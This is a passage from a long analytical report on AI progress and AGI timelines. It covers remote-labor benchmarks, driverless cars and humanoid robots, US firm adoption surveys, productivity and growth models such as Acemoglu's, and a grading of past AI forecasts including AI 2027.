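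Part of the rise came from a better setup. The first agents had one hour and little of the relevant software, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators made some of those improvements, so better models probably explain much of the rise.

AI isn't yet clearly cheaper for this work, either. Clients had paid about $600 per project on average, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per attempt. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, and someone would still have had to pick out the acceptable ones. That is within the five-to-one cost limit in the expert panel's definition of AGI, but few clients would choose it.

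The time-horizon approach fails on the Remote Labor Index because AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. AI can finish some digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours, but it can't reliably transcribe music or test a game as it is played. If gaps like these persist, they could delay AGI as the expert panel defines it.

All three tests also leave out conversation with the client. Brand and Burnham think even AI systems with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them, because people would spend their time delegating work and checking results, as programmers increasingly do.

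Medical diagnosis is closer to a conversation. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. This is strong evidence that AI's reasoning extends beyond code, but each case had a known answer, and nobody had to examine a real patient, who might be frightened or leave out important details.

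### Driverless cars, factory robots and humanoids

Driving is the physical job where AI has advanced most. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In a Waymo study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. AI already drives more safely than people in those places, but reaching that point took about 15 years, and the service still covers only a small part of the country.

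Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*, and had about 4.66 million in operation. Most of these robots repeat a programmed movement behind a barrier.

Humanoid robots are supposed to be more flexible, but the research company Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. One of the longer factory trials was at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where the robot maker Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. Its target was to place over 99% of parts correctly. At exactly 99%, a robot handling 72 parts an hour would misplace one about every 80 minutes. The forearm, which contains much of the machinery for the hand and wrist, broke most often.

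Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In 2016, AI researchers predicted a date for automated surgery that is almost two decades after Sevilla and Edelman expect mass production of capable robots to begin.

### Why robots could lag behind AGI

Hands are probably the hardest part. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while many companies train robots on videos of people working, which don't record touch. A video of someone wiring a socket, for example, doesn't show how hard they pushed. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but no similar record of touch exists, so companies have to build the sensors and collect the data themselves.

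Safety takes time to prove, even for a machine that is already safe. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. More intelligence can't reduce that number much, although a larger fleet covers the distance sooner. Walking robots can also fall on people, and Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized one.

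Manufacturers then have to build the robots. The stock of industrial robots grew by about 9% in 2024, and at that rate it would be about 12 million in 2035. The table shows when the stock would reach 100 million if AGI arrived that year. Sevilla and Edelman estimated the cost of a robot workforce of that size for the United States.

| Growth after 2035 | 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| 9% a year | 2060 |
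| 30% a year | 2043 |
| Doubling every year | 2038 |

The calculation generously assumes that every existing robot can do general work. If only a million capable robots existed in 2035, yearly doubling would take until late 2041.

People who hold the fast view think AGI would bring something like the last row. Millions of AI engineers could design better hands and test them in simulation, and every robot could download what one had learned. AI could also direct human workers through unfamiliar jobs while robots were scarce. Raw materials need not be a serious limit, because the world already makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year and a humanoid weighs perhaps a twentieth as much as a car. Once robots could build factories and more robots, output would no longer depend on how many people were available to work.

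The first few doublings would still depend on factories that people had built, and on suppliers of motors, gears and sensors that had never worked at such a scale. New designs would have to wear out in real use before anyone knew how long they lasted. A delay of five to ten years between AGI and the automation of most physical work therefore seems plausible, even with a great deal of help from AI. A delay of several decades would require robot production to keep growing at about today's pace after AGI exists. That is hard to believe unless governments restrict production or making capable robot hands turns out to need far more than better engineering.

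## How fast industries adopt AI and when output rises

Under the schedule, most industries routinely use general-purpose AI by 2040. How far they have to go depends on how AI use is measured. A quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had recently used AI, but workers use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in only about 6% of their working hours.

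### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% at the end of October 2026.

Other counts are much higher. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The last two rows of the table come from a national survey of American workers, summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

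| Source | Result | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | 25% of US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 56% of its US business customers | Paying for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | 69% of firms | An executive says the firm uses AI |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents | The respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |
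| Worker survey, spring 2026 | 39% of workers | Generative AI for work in the past week |
| Worker survey, spring 2026 | 6.3% of work hours | Hours in which generative AI helped |

Some of the difference comes from who is in the sample. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and a firm may pay for a subscription that nobody uses. But the data also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, so Ramp's figure could be too high or too low.

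AI adoption also varies with firm size, but the Census Bureau's headline figure gives every firm equal weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates an average adoption rate of 41% for these firms in recent Census surveys, against about 23% for firms with fewer than five employees.

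Differences of this kind seem to explain only a small part of the gap between a Federal Reserve survey of executives, which put 78% of the workforce at firms that use AI, and a Census Bureau survey, which found that 18% of firms did. Allen thinks they are probably the main reason for the gap, but weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. That closes 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come mostly from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial use.

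Survey wording can have a large effect on reported AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about any business function, the share rose to about 18%. In October 2026, following a presidential order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the share hardly changed.

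### How much they use it

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among workers, calling adoption "widespread but shallow". The survey asked respondents which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. The share of workers using it exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations but exceeded 70% in only one in six, and no single task had a usage rate above 70%. Clerical workers used AI less than the nature of their tasks would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

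The revenue of AI companies is growing far faster than any of these measures. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In 2025 Sevilla and Edelman thought it would be incredibly hard for AI companies to keep tripling their revenue every year. But Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Four quarters at $17 billion would bring in $68 billion, about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. Revenue can also rise quickly while most of the economy uses AI only lightly, if a small group of customers, such as software companies, buys much more.

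### Compared with computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares how fast technologies spread after their first mass-market product launched. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. Its overall adoption, including use at home, had been faster than that of either the computer or the internet.

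AI use at work has since overtaken computer use at the same stage. Allen reports that 41% of the American workforce used AI in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about a quarter of workers used a computer at work. But offices had to buy those computers, while a worker can open a chatbot in a browser for free, so rapid early adoption involves less commitment now than it did then.

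American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, fourteen years after the IBM PC. The same lag would put an AI surge in about 2036, within the schedule's second stage and much earlier than most of the dates based on electrification.

As a rough guide to the 2040 date, we can assume that AI use follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%. The ratio of users to non-users then grows by the same factor each year, about 1.65 in the Census data. The share of work hours that AI assists rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a factor of about 1.3 a year.

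| | Latest | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any function | 25% | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | Late 2036 | Early 2042 |

If routine use means a firm uses AI for something, the schedule is about eight years too slow. If it means AI helps with most of the work, 2040 looks about right, because the second curve would be near 70% at the start of that year. That curve rests on less than two years of self-reported data, and it assumes that AI can eventually help with every working hour, including those spent driving or lifting. Better AI could also make it much steeper.

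Firms' plans to use AI are useful for predicting only the near future. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these plans with later AI use. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations had become accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did.

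All these figures are for the United States. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between American and European adoption. These differences are closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether employers encourage AI use, so Europe may reach American levels some years later.

### Software

Software was probably the easiest industry to change. Programmers already had automatic tests to catch errors and tools to undo bad changes, they could deliver their product over the internet, and they didn't need a licence to write code. The information sector, which includes software and publishing, had the highest AI adoption rate in spring 2026, at 39.7%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Finance followed at 33.9%, while retail was at about 14%.

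The main change has been that programmers write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what to build and checking the result. The time spent on those tasks limits the gain, which is why Kwa's productivity estimate for Anthropic was much lower than the growth in the company's code.

Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about how long people will keep checking AI-written code. One expected experienced engineers to keep reviewing most commercial code, because companies worry about security and about code that only an AI understands. The other thought reviewers would find so few mistakes that reviewing would seem pointless, and that customers would buy from whichever company charged less. If the second view is right, human review, the largest remaining bottleneck in software, could disappear without any new invention.

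There are signs of a wider effect. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity growth since generative AI appeared has been well above both its own past rate and that of the whole economy.

### Health care

About 25% of American health care and social assistance businesses use AI, almost exactly the national rate. Nursing homes and other residential facilities use it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers.

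A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how much testing it can take to change a medical routine. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

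| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 12% fewer | – |

False alarms did not increase, and interim results showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The 12% difference could be due to chance, but it is good evidence that the AI method was no worse.

The hospitals had to drop the rule that two people read every scan, and they needed evidence that this was safe. The trial began in 2021, and the evidence arrived almost five years later. Much of that time was spent waiting to see which women developed cancer after a clear result.

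Utah is trying a quicker method. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
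- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰). That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne, but a heart drug would need a far larger trial.

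### Manufacturing

Factories are further behind. Allen's figures imply that about 12% of American manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025. Yet about 40% of manufacturing workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Most likely, office staff use it to write emails and analyse orders while the production line runs as before. Transport companies use even less AI than manufacturers, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

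To change the production line itself, a manufacturer may need sensors on old machines, software that connects them, and eventually robots, all of which bring the delays described earlier. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that AI adoption at first lowered productivity by 1.33 percentage points, with bigger losses at older firms. Early adopters grew faster later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because output dips before it rises.

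The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, thinks the same pattern holds across the economy. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) that some firms now spend so many hours working out how to use AI that their productivity has fallen, and that most have not yet used it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

### Productivity and jobs in 2026

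Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the Bureau revised this figure up from 3.6%. Over the full year, growth was 2.4%. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

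AI probably explains only a small part of that. In the worker survey, the share of hours that people said AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in a year and three-quarters. If they had turned all the extra time into output, it would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, or a seventh of the 2.4%. But they may well have spent some of it on longer breaks or low-value work. Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

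Federal Reserve economists also think AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Productivity in manufacturing, where firms use little AI, fell by 0.1% over the year. This is consistent with AI modestly raising productivity in other industries, but doesn't establish that it did.

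AI has not visibly reduced total employment. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of jobs barely changed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their staffing over the previous six months, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers.

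| | More staff | Fewer staff | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

These totals could hide losses among particular groups. Furman sees signs of disruption among young workers and in some sectors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI in more functions are more likely to have cut jobs because of it, so cuts may become more common as firms extend their use.

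Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their own firms. But on average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of those tasks worth automating and by the cost saving on each.

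| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of the economy | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Saving in labour costs on each automated task | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% |

The gain in total factor productivity over ten years is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital.

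Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling the first three would raise it eightfold, to 5.3%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with different inputs. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

Recent data suggest that Acemoglu's first two inputs were too low. They imply that AI will take on 4.6% of the economy's tasks by about 2034, but workers already say it helps with 6.3% of their hours. The third input, the saving on each task, looks about right. Workers report that AI saves them another 2.2% of hours, so the same work would have taken about 8.5% without it, a saving of roughly a quarter. If all the saved time became output, the gain would already be about 1.2% (2.2% × 0.535), nearly twice what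 Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. Workers may exaggerate their savings, but they would have to exaggerate a great deal for the ten-year forecast to be plausible.

The formula also assumes AI's abilities stay close to their 2023 level. It can estimate how much firms would gain by using such systems more widely, but it leaves out AI that learns new tasks or speeds up research.

### Bottlenecks and explosive growth

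Much better AI would not necessarily make an economy much larger. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI can do six of those hours of work instantly. The product now takes four hours, so the same workforce can make 2.5 times as many. Making the AI faster would not raise output further, because its part of the work already takes no time.

In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, output rises by a factor of:

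1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Output can rise at most | Yearly growth if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

This common argument against forecasts of rapid growth is weaker than it sounds. Even in the first row, rich countries would grow at more than twice their recent rate for two decades. The argument does rule out growth that keeps accelerating while people still have to do a large share of the work.

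The limit can be too high in practice because it assumes that everyone whose work disappears moves to the remaining tasks, and a claims handler can't become a nurse in a month. But people may also buy more of whatever becomes cheap, which would make the slow 40% matter less and the limit too low.

Explosive growth requires AI to do the remaining tasks. In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, investment in chips and better algorithms increases the share of tasks that AI can do. More automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips.

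A much simpler model shows why the loop can run away:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × (*H* + *bK*)^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and chips, and *H* is human labour. The new element is *b*, the amount of labour that AI supplies for each unit of capital.

Without AI labour, *b* is zero, and doubling capital raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3)). The extra machines have nobody to run them. Once AI labour is far larger than human labour, *H* hardly matters, and doubling capital doubles output. The economy can then grow as fast as it can reinvest:

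growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If an economy invests 25% of its output, produces as much each year as its capital is worth, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, it grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years. Today's capital is worth about three years of output, and at that ratio the same economy would grow by only about 3% a year. Growth near 20% therefore requires AI workers to be cheap as well as capable. If AI also does the research that raises *A*, growth speeds up over time instead of staying constant.

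The key assumption is that capital can eventually do every task production needs. If 40% of the work always requires people, output stops rising at 2.5 times its old level, however many chips the economy builds. For most physical goods, the capital must include robots as well as chips.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the disagreement over growth to different assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do. AI researchers expect AGI, while most economists leave it out of their estimates. Low estimates also tend to consider only what recent models can do. An economist and an AI researcher could therefore agree on every equation above and still differ by a factor of ten.

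### Projections to 2050 and 2060

Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* models four pathways. In the central one, AI spreads steadily and raises American productivity by about 3.5% over the next decade, slowly enough to avoid a lasting rise in unemployment.

| Pathway | What happens | G7 output in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Rapid adoption, and workers move easily to new jobs | 8% higher |
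| Disruption | Similar productivity gains, but rigid labour markets and lasting unemployment | – |
| Disappointment | Adoption and productivity fall short of what investors expect | 4% lower |

Even the breakthrough adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which makes output 8% higher by 2060. That is plausible if AI remains a tool for people, but too low if AGI does most desk work.

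The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in June and July 2026 how fast economies would grow if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and saw a one in ten chance of at least 10%. Emerging economies would grow by about 6%, only slightly more than in the 2000s, and some panelists feared that AI and robots would move manufacturing back to rich countries.

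An economy doubles in 35 years if it grows 2% a year, in 14 years at 5% and in seven at 10%. Three years of growth at 5% instead of 2% would add more to output than the breakthrough modelled by Oxford Economics adds by 2060. But 5% is a cautious forecast if AI has progressed rapidly and then had twenty years to spread. Sevilla and Edelman expect 10% growth by 2035. The panel's forecast makes sense if many tasks still need people in 2050, or if hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise.

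## How accurate dated AI forecasts have been

Many AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and programming. But when people predicted human-level AI or sudden changes to jobs by a certain date, the date usually passed without the change happening.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own and many from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. One of the tests was LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems.

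| Forecast | Most forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

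Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18. This ranking weakens the case for the gradual view, because the superforecasters' record was one of the better reasons to trust its dates.

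Todd blames part of his error on misreading low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score doubles every four months and has just risen from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects it to gain another two points every four months will predict 10% a year later, but the score will be 32%.

Several of the misses in the table come from the same mistake: most forecasters expected progress to slow again after it sped up in 2024. The two worst misses were on tests with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

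One-year forecasts have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the scores at the end of 2025. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and on Cybench, a test of hacking (62% against 82%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software (88% against 81%). The panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2026 was far too low.

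### The famous mathematics problem

AI researchers made the largest recent forecasting error. In December 2024, the median respondent to AI Impacts' fourth survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

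A median date leaves room for earlier outcomes, so one early arrival doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. But a constant yearly chance that added up to 50% over thirty years would give only about 4.5% in the first two. Todd's forecast was hardly better, at 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

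The 2054 date was also hard to reconcile with researchers' answers in the previous round, which gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Machines that do every task better than people would presumably also solve famous problems, yet researchers dated that single achievement seven years later. Although the two dates come from different rounds, the mismatch is another sign that respondents weren't working from a detailed timetable.

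Experts had previously underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2022 they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, five years earlier than they expected.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

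*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because its story contains many numerical predictions. For each one, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved compared with the story. A score of 1 means the same pace, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the story has the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

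Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded in February 2026 were about compute. To stop these from dominating the result, they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

They then adjusted the scenario's timeline to 65% of its original pace. The original puts the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The slower pace moves that to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

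In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. It had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, one of which was among the worst misses. The story had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The group also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, so it isn't clear which way the changes moved the average.

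A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the earlier 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's actual help with research, which drives the story, was only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. By November, Lifland and colleagues had used METR's findings at Anthropic to estimate that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. That lead may not exist if their disputed factor of 1.7 is too high. A measure that goes from far behind to ahead in nine months is too unstable to support a precise percentage.

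An outsider, the consultant Johannes Haus, has reached a similar overall figure. He split the story into 66 testable hypotheses and until recently put reality at about 70% of its projections, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The magazine found the story largely right about revenue, electricity use, data centre spending, coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. For example, China merges its AI companies' work into a national project by mid-2026 in the story, but has not done so in reality. The AI Futures Project counts its forecast of public attention to AI as its biggest error, though it now doubts that it chose a good way to measure that attention.

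Progress was generally slower than the story predicted, but revenue was higher. In the story, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual annualised revenue that month was around $65 billion.

### Predictions that came too early

The founders of AI research were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of past predictions. Several of the more recent failed forecasts below come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

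| Forecaster | Prediction | Date given | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | Computers answer questions in a way nobody can tell from a person's | 2000 | Capability |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Capability |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine exists | 2000 | Capability |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Both |
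| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Capability |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Integration |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Integration |

Hinton's advice failed much more clearly than the technology did. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. AI has since become very good at reading some scans, as the Swedish breast cancer trial showed, but a radiologist's job includes much more than reading mammograms.

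Driverless cars were late for both reasons. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but at the time its cars could not drive safely without a person watching. Waymo's cars now can, but the company still has to expand city by city. In 2016 AI researchers made a more cautious forecast, that AI would overtake people at driving trucks in 2027, which could still come true, though little time is left.

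Musk's broader forecasts gave an earlier date each time. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029. In November 2023 he said AI would surpass the smartest human within three years, and he later said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. By November 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics but still could not reliably transcribe music, so whether he was right depends on what "smarter" means.

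In January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity, published cautious, dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many give a year before which something will not happen. For instance, he predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given year. Brooks would still be right if the robot arrived in 2090, so a good score would show that he had avoided hype but not that he could predict when the robot would arrive.

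Forecasters who look only a year or two ahead have often underestimated AI test scores, while famous people have often expected whole jobs to change sooner than they did. A similar pattern appeared before the current boom, in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy in 2023 found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

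But integration doesn't always take longer than people expect. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help. The integration forecasts that failed worst claimed that AI would quickly take over a job or most of a task, which requires much more than customers willing to pay for a product.

### Limits of the record

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether its forecasters are well calibrated, meaning whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. By September 2026, only five of the 11 predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger had been resolved, and one of those was right. Even if predictions like these came true half the time, at most one of five would come true about 19% of the time.

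Those 11 are also not typical, because the Ledger covers the loudest public claims, which tend to be extreme. More ordinary predictions can do badly too. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes how the investor Nathan Benaich graded last year's ten predictions from his annual *State of AI Report*, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He grades strictly, counting a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met. But his latest list ends with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it, so he will have to decide what it meant when he grades it next year.

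The best evidence about long-range forecasting comes from Cotra's 2020 estimate of when transformative AI would become affordable, which people have checked input by input. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander says Cotra came close on both spending and the price of computation. But Cotra projected that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%.

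Over five years, algorithms become less than four times as efficient if efficiency grows 30% a year, but 243 times as efficient if it grows 200% a year. Cotra's figure came mainly from research on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while plenty remained at the frontier of AI. Cotra had named the growth rate as the least certain input, but it still threw off the forecast date.

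Small errors in pace matter more over long periods. If AI moves at 75% of the expected pace, something due in two years arrives eight months late, and something due in 35 years arrives almost twelve years late. Good accuracy over one year therefore helps little in choosing between dates for AGI. Epoch AI reported that in the survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected advanced AI soon scored about the same as people who expected it late.

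### Corrections to the schedule

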